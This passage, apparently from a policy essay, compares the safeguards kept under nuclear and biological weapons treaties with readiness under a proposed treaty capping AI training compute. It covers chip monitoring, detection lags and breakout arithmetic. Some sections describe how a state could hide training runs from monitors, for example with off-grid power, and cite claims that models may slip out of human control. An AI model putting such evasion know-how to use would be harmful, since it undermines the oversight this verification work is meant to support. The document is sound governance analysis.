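The break-even harm is sensitive to the assumptions. At a 1 per cent chance of breakout, it rises to $1 billion a month. Five months is a generous estimate of the time saved, because part of the 1961 delay was Kennedy's choice. If readiness would have saved only three months, the break-even harm at the original chance of breakout is about $333 million a month.

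The assumption that each month of delay does equal harm matters at least as much. Teller feared that the Soviet Union could prove that a finished missile defence worked within a week of leaving the treaty. Most of the damage would then come before even a well-prepared country could respond, so the months saved by readiness would be worth little. If Kistiakowsky was right that new weapons took years to develop, a few months of delay would hardly matter either. Readiness is most valuable between these extremes, when harm builds up steadily during the months it saves.

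Readiness may also change the chance of breakout. It could deter a rival by reducing the expected lead, or frighten it into moving first. Let *p₀* and *p₁* be the yearly chance without and with readiness, and let *L₀* and *L₁* be the delays in months. Readiness now pays if

h × (p₀L₀ − p₁L₁) > c

The table gives the break-even harm per month when readiness costs $50 million a year and the chance of breakout without it is 5 per cent. Readiness saves five months in both columns, but detection takes a year longer in the last one.

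| Yearly chance of breakout with readiness | Quick detection: delay falls from 8 months to 3 | Slow detection: delay falls from 20 months to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $154 million | $80 million |
| 4% | $179 million | $125 million |
| 5% (no change) | $200 million | $200 million |
| 6% | $227 million | $500 million |
| 8% | $313 million | Never pays |

If detection is quick, readiness can alarm the rival a good deal and still be worthwhile, because the chance of breakout would have to rise above 13 per cent to cancel the benefit of a shorter delay. If detection is slow, a rise to 6.7 per cent cancels it. The five months saved are then a small part of the whole delay, so the result depends mostly on how the rival reacts to the preparations.

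In this calculation, detecting a violation a month sooner helps as much as reacting a month faster. Better detection is also less likely to frighten anyone, unless it requires inspections that expose other secrets. A government with poor detection should probably improve it before spending heavily on standby equipment.

The formula leaves out the value of the agreement. If breakout would also end other benefits, such as cleaner air, then provoking it does more harm than the table suggests. But readiness may also persuade a doubtful party to sign, as it helped persuade the Joint Chiefs in 1963. Someone who valued the treaty highly could have justified spending $50 million a year on readiness for that reason alone, even with no chance of a Soviet breakout.

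### The short ban of 1978

Carter's proposal for a temporary test ban raised several of these questions in practice. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) reports that American negotiators had persuaded the Soviet Union to support a complete, indefinite ban. The Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories then questioned whether warheads would stay reliable without tests, and Carter retreated to a five-year ban. *Comprehensive Test Ban* (Brzezinski, 1978), a directive issued on 20 May by Carter's national security adviser, made the new limit and the plan to resume testing afterwards official.

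The Joint Chiefs of Staff had explained in April why an ordinary right to withdraw did not satisfy them. Officials were considering a ban with periodic reviews, at which the United States could ask for permission to test if its weapons developed faults. The Chiefs thought that asking for an amendment, or withdrawing alone, might be so politically damaging that the country would accept a serious military risk instead. They also doubted that the government would reveal which warheads had failed to make its case.

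In Rosendorff and Milner's framework, the Chiefs were complaining that escape was too hard. A fixed end date makes it easier, because a government can resume testing without accusing anyone or admitting a weakness. But it also makes escape easier for the other side, and for a government that merely finds testing convenient.

The energy secretary, the laboratory directors and the Chiefs objected that Carter had decided on a five-year term without consulting them. They won a three-year term instead, and permission for very small nuclear experiments. In June the Chiefs asked for annual funding so that testing could resume immediately when the treaty expired. They wanted a guarantee of resumption to be "an integral part of the ratification process".

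The Chiefs had already questioned whether such readiness would last. In May they agreed with the laboratory directors that too few skilled scientists would stay through a five-year halt, "even under the incentives of a strong safeguards program". Kennedy had made much the same argument in 1962. Both the directors and the Chiefs wanted testing to continue, which gave them a motive to be pessimistic, but they would also have had to run the programme.

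The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought that even a short ban would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Their officials hoped to bring in India and South Africa, which had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argued that a government would more readily give up testing for five years than forever, and that a longer treaty might follow. The British foreign secretary, David Owen, also thought that important non-nuclear states might well sign a five-year treaty. Their reasoning matches the trade theorists' argument that a way out makes an agreement easier to join.

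A three-year term was harder to defend. In November the same American officials treated it as a liability, but thought they could overcome it by presenting the ban as another step in a series of tighter limits. Neither they nor the sceptical Chiefs had much direct evidence, since no government had yet had to decide whether to sign.

Burr reports that the five-year limit caused consternation in Moscow. Yet around September, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, who ran the arms control agency, told Carter in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance* that Soviet negotiators seemed eager to finish and were still moving towards American positions on seismic stations, inspections and peaceful explosions. Both men wanted the treaty, which may have biased their account. If they were right, the time limit did not make the Soviet Union lose interest, but their memorandum does not cover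 how Moscow viewed the American plan to resume tests.

Some officials in the government also came to defend the planned return to testing. Under the American proposal, a conference in the treaty's last year would decide whether to negotiate a replacement. The Joint Staff objected when another Pentagon office suggested letting the conference consider further prohibitions more broadly. By September 1979 the Chiefs wanted no language in the preamble that might ban testing permanently. Carter had accepted a time limit to make a ban easier to approve at home, and the Chiefs were now using that limit to resist a longer ban.

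This is fairly good evidence that a way back can make a restriction harder to extend, but it does not show that the way back caused the treaty to fail. Carter's advisers feared that a test ban would endanger Senate approval of SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear forces that several of them considered more important. Relations with Moscow were also deteriorating, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any realistic hope of agreement.

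Guaranteed resumption also did not win the Chiefs' support, although the safeguards had in 1963. The Chiefs still preferred a treaty that allowed some testing throughout, but the 1978 plan offered the laboratories only very small experiments and a date for resuming tests.

### Standby plants for biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when only one side keeps a way back, and keeps it secret. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work.

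Some of Biopreparat's factories were standby plants that could make ordinary products in peacetime and switch to agents such as anthrax on orders from Moscow. Ken Alibek, who had managed one of these plants in Kazakhstan and later became Biopreparat's deputy head, described the system after he moved to the United States in 1992. That year, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet programme had continued in violation of the convention.

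Keeping these biological weapons plants ready was almost the same as cheating, because scientists had to develop suitable strains and try out production, which the convention forbids. Under Safeguard C, by contrast, American crews could practise for an atmospheric test with dummy bombs, because the LTBT banned only the explosion. The plants' secrecy also removed their main defensive benefit, since a standby plant cannot deter a rival that does not know it exists, though it could still have given Moscow a head start in a war.

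American readiness would have done little to shorten the Soviet lead. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised strong suspicions in Washington, but Western governments did not learn the programme's true scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. Reacting five months sooner would have shortened the total delay in detection and response by about 3 per cent. Under the break-even formula, a rise in the yearly chance of breakout from 5 per cent to about 5.2 per cent would have cancelled that benefit.

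The United States had no such standby plants, but this did not persuade Moscow to stop. According to Alibek, he and his colleagues believed that the Americans were running a secret programme. Without inspections, Washington had no good way to prove them wrong. But if it had kept plants ready to make biological weapons, it would have given them real evidence for that belief.

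## Choosing what to keep ready under an AI restraint agreement

Much of what a country might keep ready under an AI restraint agreement would be as versatile as the Soviet standby plants. Such an agreement would mainly limit training runs, the long computations that turn data into a working AI model. Developers measure a run's size by its compute, the number of operations it uses.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and think that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors,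 and smaller runs need no approval.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10²² operations. The table applies the same speed to larger runs. Real runs get less computation out of each chip, so they would take longer.

| Size of run (operations) | Status under the draft | Time on 16 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
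|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Largest run allowed without approval | 1 week | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Largest run allowed with approval | 2 years | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | Banned | 200 years | 4 months |

### Safeguard A: permitted research

The closest counterpart to underground testing is the research and small training runs that an agreement would still allow. This work would continue under the agreement, so nobody would have to restart it. It would also be cheap by industry standards. At the speed in the table, 100 chips worth about $3 million could complete a 10²⁴ run in four months.

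Taylor wanted underground tests to advance nuclear technology as fast as practicable, whereas Scher and colleagues want nearly the reverse for AI. Their draft lets people keep using existing AI models and makes exceptions for areas such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. But it bans research into better ways of training general AI and limits training runs above 10²² operations to methods on an approved list.

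They are this strict because permitted AI research can itself produce the restricted capability. Small underground tests could not replace high-altitude ones, but better training methods can let a small training run match what once took a large one. For example, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable yet.

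California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as the main threshold for their rules on frontier models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. According to the same report, Kaplan suggests that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. A treaty with a 10²⁶ limit might therefore restrain such a developer very little. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵.

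### Safeguard B: the people

Relatively few people know how to build the most capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the number critical to frontier work is probably in the hundreds. They cite the head of one company's research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget.

Assuming each of these people costs $1 million a year to employ, keeping 150 would cost $150 million a year and keeping all 5,000 would cost $5 billion. Permitted work could pay for much of that, since companies would still need engineers to run existing models and build products with them. People who stayed in practice could return to large training runs almost at once, while those who moved to other fields would need longer. Kennedy's doubts about keeping scientists on standby apply here too.

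Scher and colleagues treat former AI researchers mainly as a risk. Under their draft, American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do restricted research. One of their precedents is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so they would not help other countries build weapons.

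The Center paid scientists to stay away from weapons work, the opposite of what Safeguard B did. A country that wanted both an AI restraint agreement and the ability to resume development would have to keep its best teams together while convincing its rival that they were not working on the next model. That would be harder than what Los Alamos had to do under the LTBT, because the treaty allowed weapons design to continue.

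### Safeguard C: data centres, weights and plans

The AI counterparts of Johnston Island and the instrumented aircraft are a data centre, a store of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a set of training plans, including the code, data and settings for the next run. The weights and plans take up almost no space.

| What a country keeps | Time to the first resumed run | Yearly cost of holding it |
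|---|---|---|
| A data centre doing permitted work | Days to weeks | Little, since customers pay for it |
| A data centre switched off | Weeks to months | At least $72 million in the first year for 10,000 chips |
| Chips in storage | Four months or more | The same loss of value, with a cheaper building |
| No chips and no factories to make them | A decade or more | None, but the country loses their ordinary uses |
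| Stored weights | Hours to days, given a working data centre | Very little for storage, more for security |
| Training plans | Days, given a working data centre | Little, apart from keeping them up to date |

Of these times, only the decade is an estimate by Scher and colleagues. The four months are inferred from their draft, which gives countries 120 days to find their larger groups of chips and move them into declared sites. The other times are rough guesses based on the steps involved, and a government would need to test them, as the 1960s exercises tested the air drops.

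Idle chips are costly because they quickly become outdated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, so the same performance costs about 23 per cent less a year later. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s would cost about $312 million and lose about $72 million in value in the first year, not counting the cost of the building and its staff.

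A working data centre avoids most of this expense. The launch pads on Johnston Island had few other uses, but the chips that train a model can also run existing models for paying customers. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their chips in monitored sites for this purpose. Readiness would then be almost a by-product of ordinary business, but customers would lose their service when the order to resume training came. Safeguard C had the same weakness because it relied on borrowed ships and bombers. A data centre designed to serve customers might also lack the fast connections between chips that a large training run needs.

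A developer that resumed training would also have to wait for the run to finish. An atmospheric test produced its data on the day of the explosion, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take at least four months on 10,000 chips. Using 100,000 chips would cut the minimum to about 12 days. Developers also need chips for experiments before the main run, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

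Stored weights could save much of this time. Developers usually pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks well. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text (lower is better). According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability rose from 130 to 133 and then to about 140. A country that had stored a strong pretrained model could therefore make real gains without another big pretraining run.

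Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by banning more than 10²³ operations of further training on any model that existed before the agreement. But 10,000 chips could do that much in about three hours, so inspectors would have to be watching at the time. Model weights are also easy to copy, so a government that kept its best model as insurance would have to guard it against theft for as long as the agreement lasted. Anyone who stole the model would have its capabilities.

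### Safeguard D: monitoring chips and training

Monitoring is the only safeguard that a country cannot postpone until it is needed. If nobody counted the chips at the start, it would be very hard to prove later that some were missing. Scher and colleagues would give every country 120 days to list each group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and require updates at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any of these chips. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, and governments would also use satellite images, electricity data, interviews and tips from whistleblowers, who could claim asylum.

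Under the draft, a government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the call, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, the same number that Washington first asked Moscow to accept. But each inspection would need the unanimous consent of an Executive Council whose first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence.

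Counting chips would also miss progress in methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three measurements that would show some of this progress: the share of AI research that AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Outside evaluators working inside the company would monitor the figures. This could tell a government a good deal about a company that cooperates, but little about a secret programme abroad.

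### What a satellite cannot show

Unlike an atmospheric test, a training run leaves no debris for other countries to collect. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s is easy to see from space, because it needs a large site and an electrical substation and gives off a lot of heat. Each chip draws about 700 watts, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. But the same building can train a new model or run an old one, and an outside observer cannot easily tell which it is doing.

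Scher and colleagues think inspectors need physical access for this reason. Chips that report their own use might one day replace some of the visits, but today's versions are probably not secure against a determined government. Research is even harder to monitor. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice a project with many researchers and chips, but they might miss a few people looking for a new approach on ordinary computers.

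Outsiders can be months behind even when no one is trying to cheat. In December 2026 Anthropic published data on three unreleased internal models, the earliest from August. The company had broken no agreement, and its own evaluators may have known about the models, but the public learned of one close to the strongest on sale more than three months late. A rival government would have to learn of such models much sooner for a fast restart to be of much use.

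### The reserve is also the means of breakout

American crews could practise with dummy bombs without breaking the LTBT, but a working data centre has no equivalent. If the complying side can start a banned training run within days, so can a cheat with the same equipment, and 10,000 chips would finish a run just above the limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence might let a country break out of the agreement too quickly for others to stop it. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them would force a country that cheated to spend a decade or more rebuilding. Scher and colleagues chose not to dismantle them, in order to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning. Gathering the chips into a limited number of sites makes both easier,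 because other governments can watch those sites and, if necessary, disable them.

The danger of a race to restart is much more serious for AI than for nuclear testing, where it was a weak objection to Safeguard C. A lead of a few months in AI might keep growing if a system could do much of the work of building its successor. Scher and colleagues want an agreement in place before anyone trains such a system, because afterwards inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones.

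### A limit that loosens by itself

A compute limit gets weaker as developers learn to do more with each operation, whereas the LTBT's ban on atmospheric explosions meant the same thing in 1983 as in 1963. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on a single scale to compare models from different years. They estimate the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year, which they consider higher than earlier findings but broadly consistent with them.

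If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of *C* operations can do what used to take

C × gᵗ

The table shows what the largest permitted run, 10²⁴ operations, would be worth in terms of the methods available when the agreement began.

| Years after the start | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
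| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

A hundredfold gain takes 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one. After that gain, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations to train would need only 10²². Sixteen chips could train it in a week, and the draft would not require anyone to report it.

These rates come from years when researchers could work and publish freely and had more compute for experiments each year. An agreement that restricted research would presumably slow them down. If it cut the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold gain would take more than 11 years. This slowdown is the main argument for the research ban, which Scher and colleagues say they propose reluctantly. But an average can also hide sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by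 a factor of about seven.

Progress may also have sped up. In figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Larger training runs could account for some of that, so methods are not necessarily improving seven times faster. Tests of general ability have not shown a comparable acceleration (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*).

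Negotiators could plan to lower the limit every year. In the draft, the head of the technical body can lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the old limit in place and let the agreement weaken without violating it.

Another way to avoid the problem is to limit what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would cross each limit only when its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed level. This is in effect a rule for resuming that depends on progress in safety rather than on what a rival does.

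Kaplan thinks pretraining loss is a useful warning sign but a poor basis for a limit, because it ignores everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's index, according to 机器之心, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss. A limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. A company could also easily make its loss look worse, or respond to the limit with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic would add tests of finished models, but the drawback of these under a treaty is that somebody already has the model by the time it fails.

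### Leaving, restarting and dismantling

Scher and colleagues' withdrawal clause begins almost exactly like Article IV of the LTBT but requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year, the departing country must put its larger groups of chips and its chip-making equipment under the Executive Council's control or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other countries may still use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from building superintelligence.

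A country that left the LTBT was free to do what the treaty had banned, whereas a country that left the agreement in this draft would lose the means to do what it had banned. The authors fear that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow. They also mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, licences that several governments would have to renew, or data centres in third countries. They recognise that penalties do not always work, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

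Their draft provides for an eventual return to development, but not in response to cheating. It has no end date, and the parties would review it every three years. They might lift the restrictions once researchers had solved problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) for several years in a row. Other possible conditions include strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build more advanced AI.

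Whether to stay ready to resume depends largely on what one thinks the complying side would gain by resuming. In 1963, American tests could offset Soviet ones. Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence built too early would threaten everyone, whoever built it, so an American restart in response to a Chinese one would add a second danger without removing the first. If they are right, a government should spend its money on stopping the violation. Someone who thinks a careful country could build such a system safely has much more reason to want the data centres ready.

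Even Scher and colleagues write that a government might have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence itself. Their draft makes the second option difficult, so a government that doubted its rival's good faith might refuse to sign.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would rely on sabotage. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would disable the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Countries would meanwhile go on using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

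On this view, a state would not need standby data centres to catch up with a rival, because it would stop the rival instead. The threat still requires early detection and works only while data centres remain vulnerable. It also makes a suspected training run a possible cause of war. The Joint Chiefs never had to consider that risk under Safeguard C, because resuming American tests did not involve attacking a Soviet test site.

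### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes slowing AI development without halting it, to gain time for safety research. He calls for evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

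In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks it can be built safely. His principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over the whole process of building its successors. He would also keep American export controls while the government sought cooperation with China.

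Under this approach, most of what the four safeguards protect would remain in daily use. Researchers would keep their jobs, data centres would keep running, and a company could return to full speed almost immediately. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has said it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its weights. Amodei has also raised the idea of waiting some days before a company uses a new internal model in its own AI research.

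That makes a slowdown easier for a doubtful government or company to accept than dismantling chips, but also easier to abandon. Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument, since Anthropic sells AI and would lose a great deal in a full stop. The six-week delay is some evidence that he is willing to accept a loss, though a fairly small one.

### The American bills

In September 2026, three senators had proposals to restrain AI companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). John Kennedy of Louisiana was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None of the proposals had a date for a vote.

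By early December three more detailed proposals were under discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

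The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a restraint agreement. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve, or limit the inputs used to develop them. Officials could therefore restrict compute, then loosen the restriction or switch to another measure as methods improved. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. At a sixfold yearly gain in compute efficiency, a compute limit written into the law at passage would be about 15 times looser by the time those measures began.

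These proposals would restrain American developers whether or not China did the same. They resemble the laws a country would need to carry out an agreement more than the agreement itself. They would still affect readiness, because a government that can order a company to stop needs some procedure for letting it start again. In 1963 the weapons laboratories belonged to the government, so Kennedy could give the order. Today the chips, the weights and most of the experts belong to private companies with customers and shareholders.

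### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have taken two small steps. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, according to Scher and colleagues. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also supports outside evaluators inside AI companies, though this concerns the companies' conduct rather than the balance between the two countries.

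Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. In autumn 2026, Amodei was still urging Washington to seek coordination with Beijing. Neither the nuclear agreement nor the hotline limits the size of training runs or requires a country to declare, move or give up any chips.

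## Writing and testing a readiness clause for AI: a worked example

Suppose the United States and China went well beyond a hotline and capped training runs at 10²⁴ operations, but American officials doubted that China would comply. American negotiators might then ask for a readiness clause specifying what each side may keep prepared and when it may return to larger runs.

### What the Chinese evidence supports

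In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide. 青原 warned that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that AI might develop unintended goals and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It also reports that some may read the essay as only the journal's own view.

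青原's essay calls for safety red lines and systems for early warning and emergency response, but it does not propose slowing down or limiting compute. It suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. A cap on training runs would be among the most sensitive.

Chinese officials have taken some steps of their own. In 张's interview *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect pointed out that China's latest AI safety framework, from September, names loss of control as a risk. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's own record of the meeting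 adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes.

Other evidence points away from restraint. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay on slowing down "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, thought Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace" (2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

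All this suggests that people in authority in China take loss of control seriously. It does not show that Beijing would accept a binding cap. There is no record of Chinese compliance with one, so any figure for the yearly chance of a Chinese violation is a guess.

China also has reason to doubt the United States. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through treaties when it could regulate at home. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over American chip controls continued after the summit. A Chinese planner could do the calculation below with the two countries swapped.

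### Four months or eight

After a breakout, the violator's methods go on improving while the complying side waits. Let *v* be the factor by which the violator's methods improve each year, and *c* the factor for the complying side. After a delay of *D* months, made up of the detection lag and the reaction time, the violator's advantage is

A = (v ÷ c)^(D/12)

In the table, *v* is the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, and *c* is 1, which assumes that the complying side's methods do not improve.

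| Detection lag | Reaction time | Total delay | Violator's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 1.8-fold |
| 2 months | 6 months | 8 months | 3.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2 months | 8 months | 3.3-fold |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6-fold |

With an advantage of 1.8, the violator gets as much out of 10 chips as the complying side gets out of 18. Each further month taken to find the violation or to restart after it multiplies the advantage by 1.16. Sixfold a year is probably too high for a small hidden project. At threefold a year, the advantage would be 1.4 after four months and 2.1 after eight.

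Washington should pay for faster detection or a faster restart, whichever is cheaper. Faster detection is probably cheaper at declared data centres. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter, fitted outside the chips, that can reveal a training run disguised as the ordinary work of serving models to customers. When the training run is long, the paper's statistical test catches most such cheating within a day.

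Nobody can promise to find a hidden site within two months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred. A determined government could therefore run a large site without drawing on the public grid, and finding it might depend on a defector or a supplier's records.

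The formula covers methods but not the size of the runs. If the violator trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap, its total advantage after four months would be about 18-fold. The complying side could remove the tenfold part fairly quickly, since 10,000 chips can finish a run of that size in about 12 days, but the gap in methods would remain until its researchers caught up.

The formula also assumes that the two sides start level. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead survived under the cap, the United States would still be three months ahead after a four-month delay, but one month behind after eight. China would start seven months behind, and four months of secret American work would widen the gap to 11 months.

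Catching up may also take longer than the lead suggests, because a follower learns a good deal from the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind a leader that has stopped. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, or only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

Gan also assumes that both sides keep adding chips during a pause, so a secret project gets faster over time. In the main example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. By that measure, an eight-month delay would be short enough at the start of the agreement but too long two years later, while a four-month delay would still be short enough. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not data on the two countries, but they suggest that reaction times for AI should get shorter as an agreement ages, whereas the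 targets for atmospheric tests got longer.

### What permitted research changes

If the complying side keeps improving its methods through permitted research, *c* is more than 1 and the violator gains less. But every improvement also lets people do more with a run below the cap.

| Complying side's yearly gain | Violator's advantage after 4 months | After 8 months | What the cap allows after 2 years, compared with the start |
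|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | The same |
| 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.3 times as much |
| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold | 4 times as much |
| 3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 9 times as much |

If research produced a threefold gain each year, a country that did research and took eight months to respond would be better off than one that did none and took four months. But that research would also make the cap much less restrictive after two years.

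The table also assumes that the violator cannot copy the complying side's results. In Gan's example, the follower at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader. If American laboratories published their permitted research, a secret Chinese project would add those results to its own, and much of the benefit shown in the table would disappear.

Negotiators could permit safety research and restrict other research. In Gan's example, an agreement holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The agreement holds for about 19 months, or about 25 if both countries also commit to verified safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting.

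But someone has to define safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather restrict some harmless work than let a company relabel work on improving its models as safety research. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. That second choice is reasonable for slowing companies down, but less so under a treaty, where a new method found with a few chips could be what a violator needs.

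Checking the research itself would take much more than power meters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding secret projects and others for watching declared organisations. It ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits, so a negotiator could not yet tell from the ranking how much cheating they would catch.

### Drafting the clause

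The United States could easily make a one-sided promise, like the one it made in 1963, because China would not have to agree to it. But China would probably respond with a reserve of its own, and the United States would have no say in how large it was. A mutual clause could limit the size of both reserves.

The level of that ceiling matters. If China could keep as many standby chips as the United States, it might need closer to 4.4 months than 12 to catch up, and Gan calculates that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American negotiators would therefore want unequal ceilings, and Beijing would have good reason to refuse them. Low equal ceilings may be the most that both could accept. The text would also have to define a chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track and control AI hardware, covers only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards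 or ordinary processors.

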